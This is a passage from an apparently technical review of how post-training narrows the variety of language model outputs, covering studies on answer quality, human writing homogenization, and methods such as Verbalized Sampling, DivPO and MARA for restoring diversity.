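When only the finished model is available, the developer's description of its training is often the most useful evidence. Repeated sampling can reveal the model's favourite outputs but not which training stage produced them. If the weights are available, a user can also compare answers in the usual chat format with plain continuations of an opening line. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that post-trained models wrote more varied stories without the chat format, so a large difference would suggest that the narrowing is partly tied to that format. If another company's model has the same favourites, the two models may share training data or a teacher model. An open model with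 a similar training recipe can suggest which stage to suspect, but Think and Instruct lost their variety at different stages despite having the same developer and base model.

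## Judging whether the loss is harmless in a model's answers

Post-trained models repeat themselves more than base models do, but that isn't necessarily bad, since many of a base model's answers are unusable. People who think little of value is lost give four main reasons: the missing answers were bad, a single longer answer now contains the variety that used to be spread across several, people prefer the results, and models evidently still produce new things. Each reason is partly true, but none holds for every kind of task.

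### Only bad answers disappear

If a model stops writing broken programs and failed jokes, its answers become more alike, but its users may have more good ones to choose from. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* by counting only the distinct answers that pass a quality check.

They took 108 programming-contest problems and removed the actual task, leaving only a description of the input. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt and could write any function that processed that input. A program was acceptable if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two programs counted as different if their outputs differed on at least one test. No person or model had to rate the programs.

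Shypula and colleagues found that base models looked the most varied by embedding distance. But models with preference optimization wrote more distinct working programs than base models (by about 1.3 standard deviations) and SFT models (by about 0.8), although their programs were more alike in wording and structure. Among working programs alone, the preference-optimized models repeated themselves more than the SFT models. They still wrote more distinct working programs overall because many more of their programs worked.

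Both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model and an assistant each give 20 answers to a request for a coffee joke, and every failed answer fails in a different way.

| | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Good jokes | 8 | 18 |
| Times the mugging joke appears | 4 | 13 |
| Different good jokes | 5 | 6 |
| Chance that two answers differ | 97% | 59% |
| Chance that two good jokes differ | 79% | 49% |

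In 20 answers, the assistant offers one more good joke than the base model, so someone who reads them all is slightly better off. But its good jokes are much more repetitive. The chance that two answers differ is 38 percentage points lower for the assistant overall and 30 points lower among the good jokes, so about 78% of the drop remains after the failures are removed.

Which model is more useful depends on how easily someone can discard the failures. The base model would need 45 attempts to produce 18 good jokes. If it kept finding new good jokes at the same rate, those 18 would include ten different jokes, compared with the assistant's six. A computer can discard code that fails, but somebody has to read the jokes to find the bad ones.

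In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos and colleagues measured how much of Olmo 3's drop in diversity remained when they compared only correct answers. They used embedding distance on six tasks with checkable answers.

| Task | Share of the drop that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following checkable instructions, such as format rules (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tests) | 57% to 64% |
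| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Writing Python functions (HumanEval) | less than 10% |

Nearly all the variety lost on HumanEval was in wrong programs, while most of the variety lost on IFEval was in answers that followed the instructions. The HumanEval figure may understate how much useful variety was lost, because embeddings can miss differences in how programs are built. The correct programs from Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, were fairly alike on a separate measure of program structure.

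Some of these losses are also small in absolute terms. The base model's correct answers to school mathematics problems already varied little, with the equivalent of only 1.7 different answers, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the finished assistants.

Stories have no correct answers, so Shypula and colleagues had a model judge score each story's quality and each pair's similarity. They multiplied each pair's two quality scores by how different the stories were, which gives quality a lot of weight. With a simple prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model scored 56 out of 100 for quality and 60 for variety. The Tulu 3 DPO model built on it scored 90 for quality and 25 for variety. Their combined scores were almost identical, at 18.0 and 17.9, although the DPO model's stories had less than half the variety.

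The paper concludes that preference optimization raises the combined score for stories, but its raw scores don't clearly support this. By a count of those scores, models trained with DPO or reinforcement learning beat their SFT counterparts in only 10 of 21 matched comparisons. Meta's own Llama 3.1 assistants scored lower than their base models at both sizes and with all three prompts. The reinforcement-learning models in the 21 comparisons come from the Tulu 3 recipe, which uses verifiable rewards at that stage, so their results don't come purely from optimizing for approval. The evidence that users get more good options is therefore much stronger for programs than for stories.

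### The variety moves inside one answer

Most people who ask a chatbot a question read only one answer, so they never see how much its answers vary. An answer that explains several views may serve them better than one that picks a view at random. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that post-training reduces variation between answers but puts more views in each one. Overton pluralism, named after the Overton window of acceptable opinions, means presenting the range of reasonable views in one answer.

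They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 contested yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, such as who was the greatest woman in history. Each model answered every question five times. On the contested questions, the vocabulary overlap between a model's answers was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model (1 means identical sets of words). But the base model usually answered either yes or no, while the chat model presented both sides much more often.

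Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model had dropped anything useful. They had GPT-4 judge whether each chat answer covered the information in the base model's answers to the same open-ended question. When a base answer had information the chat answer lacked, GPT-4 usually rated that base answer unhelpful.

Some of the narrowing didn't require training. When the researchers put a few example answers in the base model's prompt, its answers became better and more alike. The overlap between them rose about a third of the way to the chat model's level on contested questions, and more than halfway on open-ended ones. A model prompted to answer like an assistant will naturally produce fewer forum pages and scraps of code.

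The comparison favours the chat model in one respect, which is answer length. Its answers to contested questions averaged 412 words and the base model's averaged 37, so one chat answer was more than twice as long as five base answers combined and had far more room to cover what they said. The study was limited to small models and English questions, and the researchers warn that it doesn't show that chat models handle diverse viewpoints well in high-stakes settings.

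Covering a small base model's answers is also an easier test than covering what people think. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 60 questions with 1,208 participants representative of the US population. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1 for covering people's viewpoints. Single answers may therefore present more views than before and still omit many that people hold.

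A model can also raise its apparent coverage by inventing views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a view should count only if people support it or regard it as defensible. It is difficult to settle who should decide which views qualify, and the choice affects the score.

The argument works much less well for a poem or a story. An essay on whether to tax sugar can include the cases for and against, but a story can't end with the narrator both leaving and staying. Combining five plots in one text produces a different story, probably a muddled one. A model can still list ten jokes or five opening lines in one reply if asked, but this is impractical for anything long. Lake and colleagues left out most requests to write or rewrite documents, so their results aren't evidence about creative writing.

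### People prefer the result

A narrower range of stories could be acceptable if readers like nearly every new story better than the old ones. Olmo 3 fits this description. Karouzos and colleagues had a model judge compare stories, and it picked those from both finished assistants over the base model's in more than 97% of cases. The effective number of different stories in a set of 16 fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for the assistants.

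Model judges are imperfect raters of fiction, but a margin this large probably reflects a real difference, since base models' stories often become incoherent. The assistant is the better choice for someone who wants one story.

Such comparisons don't determine the value of a set of stories, because a second copy of a good story adds little to the first. If we assume, as a simplification, that Olmo 3's effective numbers are real counts, that all of a model's stories are equally good, and that repeats are worth nothing, then the assistant's set is worth 2.6 times as much as one of its stories, and the base model's set is worth 6.9 times as much as one of its own. The base model's set is therefore worth more if its stories are at least 38% as good as the assistant's, even if the assistant's stories win every comparison.

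The 97% win rate doesn't show whether the assistant's stories are that good, because it measures how often they win, not by how much. To find out, researchers would have to ask people to choose between whole sets of stories, or to say how much they would give up for a more varied set.

A model can also rank poorly on average and still produce the favourite output. In West and Potts's poetry contests, the base model's poems had the worst median rank for preference (10.5 out of 15), yet one of them won its contest, although a single win in four contests could easily be luck.

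### Models plainly produce new things

AI models made important mathematical discoveries in 2026, which show that such models can produce something new. In *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, The Decoder (May 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

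In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discussed a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable. The conjecture is about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed, and the counterexample shows it is false in three or more dimensions. Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

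These results are novel, since nobody had solved either problem before. But unusual ideas have a protection in mathematics that they lack in fiction, because people can verify them whether or not they like them. Someone can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by calculating a determinant and confirming, for instance, that two different inputs give the same output.

An automatic check also makes rare successes useful, because if one attempt in 10,000 works, a computer can often discard the other 9,999. A novelist looking for one brilliant plot among 10,000 would have to read them all or rely on a model judge, whose preferences may be part of the problem. A model could therefore have a very narrow default style in fiction and still make discoveries in mathematics.

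We also can't tell from the discoveries how preference optimization affected either model. To find out, we would need to run the same search with a version of the model trained without it. A model might be capable of great novelty despite being trained on approval, or that training might have little effect on mathematics.

### Where the loss costs something

The kind of variety that is useful depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight kinds. Someone who asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country wants the same answer every time. Someone who asks how many divisors 196 has also wants one answer, but might benefit from seeing different ways to reach it. Someone who asks for a riddle should get a different one each time.

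Variety is indirectly useful for factual questions because a common way to detect an unreliable answer is to ask several times and check whether the answers agree. *The Alignment Tax* tested this with 790 questions that often lead people to false answers. On 40% of them, all ten of an assistant's answers shared enough wording to count as one answer, whether it was right or wrong. On those questions, agreement separated correct answers from errors no better than chance, while the model's uncertainty about each token did slightly better.

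The severity depended on the model. All ten answers matched on 28.5% of questions for the post-trained version of Qwen3-14B, compared with 1% for its base model. The rate was only 0.5% for a Tulu 3 model, so post-training doesn't necessarily destroy this warning sign. The same paper grouped answers by word overlap, and a looser test based on embeddings raised the 40% figure to 79%, so the size of the problem is uncertain even for one model.

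On hard problems, a model that repeats its answers wastes extra attempts. Karouzos and colleagues collected 16 answers to each school mathematics problem. Using the most common answer instead of a single attempt raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by only 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, though, so it had little room to improve.

A fairer comparison uses two models of equal accuracy. Think with its reasoning switched off solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, and so did a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics directly from the base model. The second model's correct answers were twice as diverse as Think's. Choosing the most common of several answers to each problem raised the second model's accuracy by 15 points and Think's by 7.

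The better model can even depend on the number of attempts. On HumanEval, Think solved 87.7% of the problems in one try, and Instruct, the version that answers directly, solved 81.2%. With 16 tries, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think 95.7%. Think is therefore the better choice here for a developer who will run only the first program, and Instruct is better for one who can generate 16 and test them automatically.

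On the questions that often lead people to false answers, taking the most common answer made every Olmo 3 model less accurate than using a single answer. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to models settling on the popular misconception. But the base model had the same problem, so post-training can't fully explain it.

On questions about contested values, the danger is that a reasonable view disappears even though every answer looks good and the wording still varies. Presenting several views in one answer helps, but models don't do this consistently. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compares models' answers with the range of points people made in real discussions. The models covered fewer views when given the user's beliefs. People who mention their own opinion may therefore be the least likely to be shown other views.

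People most often want variety in creative work, but that is also where they find it hardest to agree on what counts as variety. When Jain and colleagues asked people whether two answers were meaningfully different, raters agreed 99% of the time on questions with one correct answer but only 74% of the time on creative writing.

One way around this is to compare model outputs with the range of what people write. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, did this for finding unusual uses for everyday objects, listing unrelated words, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted a person's text as covered if at least one model output was close to it in embedding space. For comparison, they measured how well an equally large sample of other people's texts covered the same material. The table shows averages for five open assistants at a temperature of 1.

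| | Unusual uses | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts covered by a model | 50% | 55% | 53% |
| Human texts covered by other people | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Model outputs outside the human range | 8% | 3% | 4% |
| Other people's texts outside that range | 10% | 7% | 10% |

The models missed about half of what people wrote, and the gap was largest for the most unusual texts. In a closer look at one model's fan fiction, the human passages it missed were more likely to include characters from outside the Harry Potter books or to be written in fragments. Fragmentary prose may just be bad writing, but bringing in an outside character is a legitimate choice, so not all of the missing material was bad.

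The last two rows come closer to measuring novelty. A new text by a person fell outside the range of existing human texts more often than a model's output did, although nonsense can fall outside it too. Yang and colleagues didn't test any base models, so we can't tell from their results how much of this gap comes from post-training. But the results do show that these assistants leave out many unusual things that people write, so the loss is hardest to dismiss for someone who wants an unfamiliar idea.

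## Checking whether the narrowing reaches what people write

People edit what a model gives them, reject some of it and mix the rest with their own ideas, so a repetitive assistant doesn't necessarily make its users' writing repetitive. To find out whether it does, researchers have many people write on the same subject, some with a model's help and some without.

### Essays written with a base model and a tuned one

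Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, came closest to isolating the effect of training on human feedback. They hired 38 people with writing or copyediting experience to write argumentative essays of about 300 words on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer produced three essays on different topics: one alone, one with OpenAI's base model davinci, and one with the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. This gave 100 essays per condition. When writing with a model, writers pressed the tab key to see five suggested continuations. They had to do this at least five times per essay but didn't have to accept any suggestions.

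Writers used the two models about equally, accepting around 70% of suggestions from each. The base model supplied 36% of the text and the tuned model 32%, so heavier use can't explain the tuned model's larger effect.

To compare content, Padmakumar and He had another model summarize each essay as a list of key points. They then scored each list from 0 to 1 on how much wording it shared with the lists for other essays on the same topic.

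| | Alone | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points between essays | 0.1536 | 0.1578 | 0.1660 |
| Distinct key points, as a share of all | 94.1% | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Similarity among the five suggestions | | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Essays written with the tuned model were 8% more similar to one another than essays people wrote alone, and significantly more similar than those in either other group. The 3% rise with the base model could be due to chance. The drop in distinct key points ranged from about 3 to 6 percentage points across the four settings Padmakumar and He tried for how alike two points must be to count as the same.

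These effects are small, but the model wrote only a third of each essay. The parts people typed themselves were no more repetitive than usual, so the narrowing came from the text the model supplied. Writers didn't start imitating the model within a single essay, although they might with longer use.

The statistical significance of the similarity result is less certain than it looks. Padmakumar and He used an ordinary test for similarity. Jo and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* that ordinary tests understate the uncertainty in such scores, which aren't independent because each text is compared with all the others. However, Padmakumar and He also found a significant drop in distinct key points using a permutation test, which relies less on assumptions like independence.

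This comparison is the best evidence that a model's post-training can narrow what people write, but it doesn't isolate the effect of optimizing for approval. The tuned model had also gone through SFT, and davinci was an older base model, so the two may have differed before any post-training. A cleaner experiment would offer writers suggestions from an SFT model and from the same model after preference optimization.

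### More novel one by one, more alike together

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence adventure story for young readers, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone. A second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

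Stories by writers with access to one AI-generated idea scored 5.4% higher for novelty than stories by people writing alone, and stories by writers with access to five scored 8.1% higher. The 8.1% increase is about 0.3 points on a nine-point scale, from an average of about 3.8. Readers also found the stories in both AI groups more enjoyable.

Stories written with access to GPT-4's ideas were more alike than stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compared the embedding of each story with the average embedding of the others in its group. Among people writing alone, the similarity scores spanned 8.1 points on a 100-point scale. Access to one idea raised the average score by 0.87 points (10.7% of that span), and access to five raised it by 0.72 points (8.9%). The stories were also more similar to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests that writers anchored on them.

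Both results can be true because readers rate a story against what they have read before, while similarity depends on the other stories in the group. Suppose ten people writing alone produce ten different shipwreck stories, which readers rate 4 for novelty. With a model's help, the ratings rise to 5, but six of the stories involve a magic compass. A reader who sees only one of those six may find the compass new.

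Readers in the experiment had little chance to notice repetition, because each rated six stories, only two of them on the same topic. If a fifth of the stories on a topic shared a plot, only about 4% of readers would see that plot in both of their stories on that topic.

The gains in novelty also went mainly to writers who had scored low on a short creativity test. High scorers gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser found no evidence that AI ideas improved the best stories, so a publisher looking for a hit might benefit little from them.

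Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by asking the model, but if everyone does so, the stories become less varied as a group. The size of the effect may depend on their design, since every request on a topic used the same fixed prompt. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* extends the experiment with plots from ten AI personas and reports that varying the source of ideas can reduce this loss of variety.

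### The average across experiments

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 effects from 19 studies and found that using AI made people's creative work slightly but significantly more alike. A conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen piece of AI-assisted work would score higher than a randomly chosen unassisted piece about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

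The effect was larger when people generated ideas for a specific problem, such as improving public transport, than in open-ended exercises such as listing uses for a paperclip. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the effect continues after people stop using AI and occurs outside the laboratory. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that both findings rest on few studies, and that the included studies had to compare people using AI with people working alone. The average therefore describes the effect of using AI, regardless of how the AI was trained.

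### Trends since ChatGPT and experiments with rewriting

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) covers the largest collection of texts, more than 880,000. Most of them belong to a before-and-after comparison. In much smaller rewriting experiments, the paper reports that AI rewriting reduces variation in writing complexity by 21% to 50% while largely preserving content.

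Sourati and colleagues compared writing from before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. They collected about 318,000 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 abstracts of computer science papers, starting in 2018, and calculated how much the texts varied in complexity each month. After the launch, this variation began to fall or fell faster in all three collections. It had already been falling in the abstracts.

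They then tested whether the share of AI-written text in one month helped predict variation in later months. It did for the stories and abstracts but not for the news articles, although variation in the news articles dropped most sharply at launch. The result for the stories is fragile because the test allowed for delays of up to 20 months, with only two years of data after the launch, and fitted about 40 coefficients to 63 months of data. Even a robust correlation wouldn't rule out changes in who was writing as the cause.

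The rewriting experiments are better evidence of cause and effect. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro edit 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. In the main results, which cover requests to rephrase the text or correct its grammar, variation in complexity fell by about 16% to 51% in 11 of 12 combinations of model, request and collection. It rose by 23% in the remaining combination, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

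A smaller spread in complexity isn't necessarily bad, since untangling the most convoluted sentences reduces it. But the edits also removed some information about the writers. In a further test, classifiers were worse at inferring traits such as age and personality from the edited texts than from the originals, though still better than chance.

The claim that content survives rests mostly on embedding similarity, which was above 0.95 between the original and the rewrite in 87% of cases. Such scores can miss details that matter in fiction. In one example, a narrator struggles against leather bindings on a wooden chair, and GPT-3.5's more concise version drops both the leather and the wood. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) cites experiments by Abdulhai and others in which models substantially changed the meaning and made the writing less personal, even when asked to edit only the grammar.

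AI editing still seems to affect a text's style less than AI generation does. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) found that measures of style could separate AI-edited text from AI-generated text but were much worse at separating AI-edited text from human writing.

When writers also get their ideas from a model, the content may narrow while the wording becomes more varied. Moon, Kushlev and colleagues proposed this pattern in *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening* and tested it with personal statements that 372,793 college applicants wrote before and after ChatGPT's release. Sourati and colleagues' rewriting experiments couldn't have detected this pattern, because people had already supplied the content.

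### Approval training or a shared source?

Any source of ideas that many people share can make their writing more alike, even if nobody trained it on approval. But this happens only if the source is more repetitive than the people who use it. Suppose, as an invented example, that two people writing alone make the same point 2% of the time, and a person's point matches a model's equally often. Both people take a share $s$ of their points from the same model, and two points from that model match with probability $C$. The chance that their points match is then

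$$0.02 + s^2\,(C - 0.02)$$

When $s$ is 35%, close to the share of text the models supplied in Padmakumar and He's experiment, a varied model with $C$ at 5% raises the chance of a match from 2% to 2.4%. A repetitive model with $C$ at 20% raises it to 4.2%. If people take 70% of their points from the repetitive model, the chance rises to 10.8%, so doubling $s$ quadruples the increase.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a trial that fits this pattern. Essays by heavy AI users formed a small cluster apart from human essays, while essays by people who used AI only for advice or information were closer to the human ones. Heavy users also considered their essays less creative and less in their own voice. But the two groups may have differed from the start if people chose how heavily to use the model.

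Post-training can raise $C$, and Padmakumar and He's comparison suggests that it did. Doshi and Hauser, the meta-analysis, and Sourati and colleagues measured only the combined effect of how repetitive a model is and how much people rely on the model. They had no base model for comparison, so their results can't show how much of the narrowing comes from approval training. Sourati and colleagues attribute the narrowing to both next-word prediction and annotators' preferences, but tested neither explanation. Spreading people across several companies' assistants may not reduce the narrowing much, since different models often give similar answers.

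The link to approval is more direct for individual words. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had the base and post-trained versions of a small Llama model continue about 9,900 medical abstracts. The post-trained version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version. The base figure reflects only one or two occurrences, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but many other words also became more common.

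Juzek and Ward then tested whether people prefer such words. They recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries, to resemble the workforce many companies hire for preference ratings, and kept 4,039 ratings after quality checks. Participants chose between two abstracts generated from the same keywords and picked the one with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time.

This preference is tiny, but with beta at 0.1, a perfectly trained model that initially produced both versions equally often would produce the preferred one 72% of the time. The experiment used only 30 pairs, and the abstracts in each pair differed in more than the target words, so raters may have been responding to those other differences. The result also doesn't show that raters prefer familiar wording, since the base model hardly ever used words such as "nuanced".

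### Writers who want to stand out

A common reply is that people will notice when everyone's writing sounds the same and will try to be different. Experiment participants often have no reason to do this and may accept the first suggestion to finish sooner, so Jo and Raghavan paid some of theirs for originality. In one study, 200 people wrote short stories, and in another, 400 wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera. Half could chat freely with GPT-5 mini. Within each half, some competed for bonuses for the most original texts, while others earned a bonus for meeting a standard of technical quality.

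The model's first full drafts were very similar to one another, and many of the stories began with the narrator waking up. People changed the drafts considerably. On embedding measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more alike than the final texts. But in 19 of 28 tests, the final texts were still significantly more alike than texts people wrote alone.

In the pitch study, AI users who competed for an originality bonus wrote pitches that were more varied, on six of seven embedding measures, than those of AI users rewarded for quality. The difference in the story study was mostly in the same direction but could be due to chance. Even with the originality bonus, AI users' writing was less varied than that of people writing alone. Because only the originality bonus was competitive, competition may have contributed to the difference between the two incentives.

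The extra variety seems to have come mainly from people's own writing. In the pitch study, people paid for originality typically had 67% of their three-word sequences traceable to the model, compared with 87% for people paid for quality. In the story study, people paid for originality spent up to 50% longer writing prompts without a matching gain in variety. Participants with more AI experience relied more on the model's text, so familiarity with these tools may not prevent the narrowing.

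Signs of a reaction also appear outside experiments. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that "delve" and several other words became much less common in paper abstracts soon after people identified them as typical of ChatGPT in early 2024. "Significant", another word that ChatGPT favours, kept becoming more common. Geng and Trotta suggest that researchers had started choosing or editing the model's output more carefully, although changes to the models could also have contributed. Either way, the decline affected words that had attracted attention, and less conspicuous habits could continue.

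Mezeklieva (2026), in *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, tested how long people can keep making text sound different from a model's writing. Participants edited a news article to make it sound more human, then passed it to the next person. The simulated model they were trying to differ from adopted each round of changes. People kept finding edits that they thought worked, but the vocabulary of the articles became steadily less varied. Writers trying not to sound like a machine may all avoid the same words and end up sounding more alike.

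## Choosing a way to keep variety

When a model's answers are too alike, a user of a chat assistant can only edit them or change the prompt. A developer who fine-tunes the model can also change the preference data or the training objective, and a company that trains models from scratch can also change what they first learn to imitate.

### Changing the prompt

Verbalized Sampling, the prompting method that Zhang and colleagues developed, asks for several answers at once and a probability for each. For the coffee joke, the prompt is:

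> Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities. Tell me a joke about coffee.

A model with mode collapse gives the most typical response to any request. It tells the mugging joke when asked for one joke, but it gives five different jokes when asked for five, because a typical list has no repeats. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for several jokes with their probabilities restores more variety, because the most typical response is then a distribution of jokes that resembles the distribution the base model learned.

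They compared this prompt with plain requests for one answer and for a list of five, using 30 answers per topic for each prompt. The first three rows of the table show embedding diversity as a percentage, averaged over models. The last three show how people rated pairs of answers, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| | One answer | List of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
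| Poems, embedding diversity | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories, embedding diversity | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, embedding diversity | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of the plain request and recovered about 67% of the base model's diversity. For jokes, asking for a simple list gets nearly all of the benefit. For stories, people saw almost no improvement from the list and a modest one from adding probabilities. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also found that asking for all the answers in one prompt gave a more diverse set than asking for one or two at a time.

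The probabilities aren't accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the model told the mugging joke five times out of five when asked for one joke, yet that joke doesn't appear in the list with probabilities. The probabilities can still be used to control variety. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers became more varied as the requested probability fell from below 0.1 to below 0.01 and then below 0.001.

These gains seem to conflict with *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, which concludes that the loss of diversity is in the model's weights and can't be fixed only by changing how the model is used. But the only such change it tested was switching off the model's reasoning. The same weights produce different probabilities for each prompt, so training can narrow the answers to "tell me a joke" while leaving the model able to tell other jokes when asked differently.

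Prompting doesn't fully restore variety, though. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Llama and Qwen models brainstorm before writing a story, or write several stories in one conversation with an instruction to vary them. Both prompts left the stories clearly less varied than the base models'. Larger instruction-tuned models were generally less varied than smaller ones, even with most of these prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models gained more variety from Verbalized Sampling, but they could still end up less varied than smaller models if they started from a lower level.

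The main drawback of both kinds of list is that they lowered quality, although less in larger models. Asking for too many answers at once lowered it further. Asking the model to think step by step before writing its list avoided the drop in larger models. Lists are also impractical for long texts. To check whether the method is working, a user can run the same prompt several times in new conversations. If the same five jokes come back each time, the answers vary within each list but not between conversations.

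### Changing the preference data

Developers who build their own preference pairs can choose pairs that favour rare good answers. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this, called DivPO, which keeps the DPO loss and changes only which answers go into each pair.

Suppose a model writes these five responses to the coffee prompt, with invented scores from a reward model:

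| Response | Score | Chance that the model writes it |
|---|---|---|
| The mugging joke | 10 | 50% |
| Cold brew on a gap year | 8.5 | 2% |
| Decaf that has given up | 6.5 | 1% |
| A pun that doesn't work | 3.5 | 8% |
| Unrelated words | 2 | 0.1% |

Ordinary DPO would typically pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest, so the model would learn to prefer the mugging joke to the unrelated words. DivPO sets a tolerance, $\rho$, as a fraction of the range of scores. The range here is 8, so with $\rho$ at 0.25, responses within 2 points of the top score count as good and those within 2 points of the bottom count as bad. The good responses are the mugging joke and the cold brew joke, and DivPO picks the rarer one as the preferred response. The bad responses are the failed pun and the unrelated words, and DivPO picks the more common one as the rejected response. The model therefore learns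 to prefer the cold brew joke to the failed pun.

An answer can count as rare because the model gives it a low probability, because it uses uncommon words, or because a model judge rates it the most different. Lanchantin and colleagues used low probability when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on real user requests. They then counted distinct words across 32 answers per prompt and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

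| | Distinct words | Win rate, adjusted for length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,393 | 23.6% | 2,643 |
| DPO | 995 | 41.3% | 1,915 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 0.1 | 1,181 | 42.7% | 1,978 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 0.4 | 1,455 | 42.3% | 2,138 |
| DivPO, $\rho$ = 0.5 | 1,909 | 31.3% | 3,878 |

With $\rho$ at 0.4, DivPO produced 46% more distinct words than DPO at about the same win rate, and the answers were only 12% longer. With $\rho$ at 0.5, the win rate fell by 11 points and the answers nearly doubled in length. A developer should watch for a falling win rate together with much longer answers. In the coffee example, a tolerance of 0.5 would let the mediocre decaf joke into the good set, and DivPO would then choose it because it is the rarest.

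In a test on five-word story outlines, DivPO's were 75% more diverse than DPO's but scored 6% lower for quality. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (2025) points to this trade-off and instead includes each example's difference from the others in the training objective.

DivPO can promote only answers that appear in the sample. A joke that the model tells 1% of the time has a 28% chance of appearing in 32 attempts, and one that post-training has almost eliminated will hardly ever appear. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) addresses this by also sampling from the base model. The assistant rewrites the base model's answers, a filter removes unsafe or unresponsive ones, and the training pairs favour answers that add something different. The rewriting step needs checking, because the assistant may make an odd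 idea conventional when it tidies up the answer.

### Changing the objective

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward itself. Under the usual objective, a rare answer needs a higher score than a common one to end up equally likely, so their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), adds exactly the missing amount. It replaces the reward $R(y)$ with

$$\bar{R}(y) = \begin{cases} R(y) & \text{if } R(y) < \tau \\ R(z) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) & \text{if } R(y) \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

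where $\tau$ is the score an answer needs to count as good, and $z$ is the good answer that the reference model was most likely to give.

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.8 and beta is 0.1. The mugging joke scores 0.9 and has a probability of 60% under the reference model, while the cold brew joke scores 0.85 and has a probability of 2%. The mugging joke is $z$, so its reward stays at 0.9. The cold brew joke's reward becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × ln(60/2), or 1.24. A perfectly trained model would tell the two jokes equally often, whereas with the original scores it would tell the mugging joke about 49 times as often as the cold brew joke.

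The cold brew joke would get 1.24 whether its original score was 0.81 or 0.99. MARA thus ignores differences between good answers, including any slight preference for familiar ones. It can't help an unusual answer that the reward model wrongly scores below $\tau$. If a rare but bad answer wrongly scores above $\tau$, MARA gives it a large bonus.

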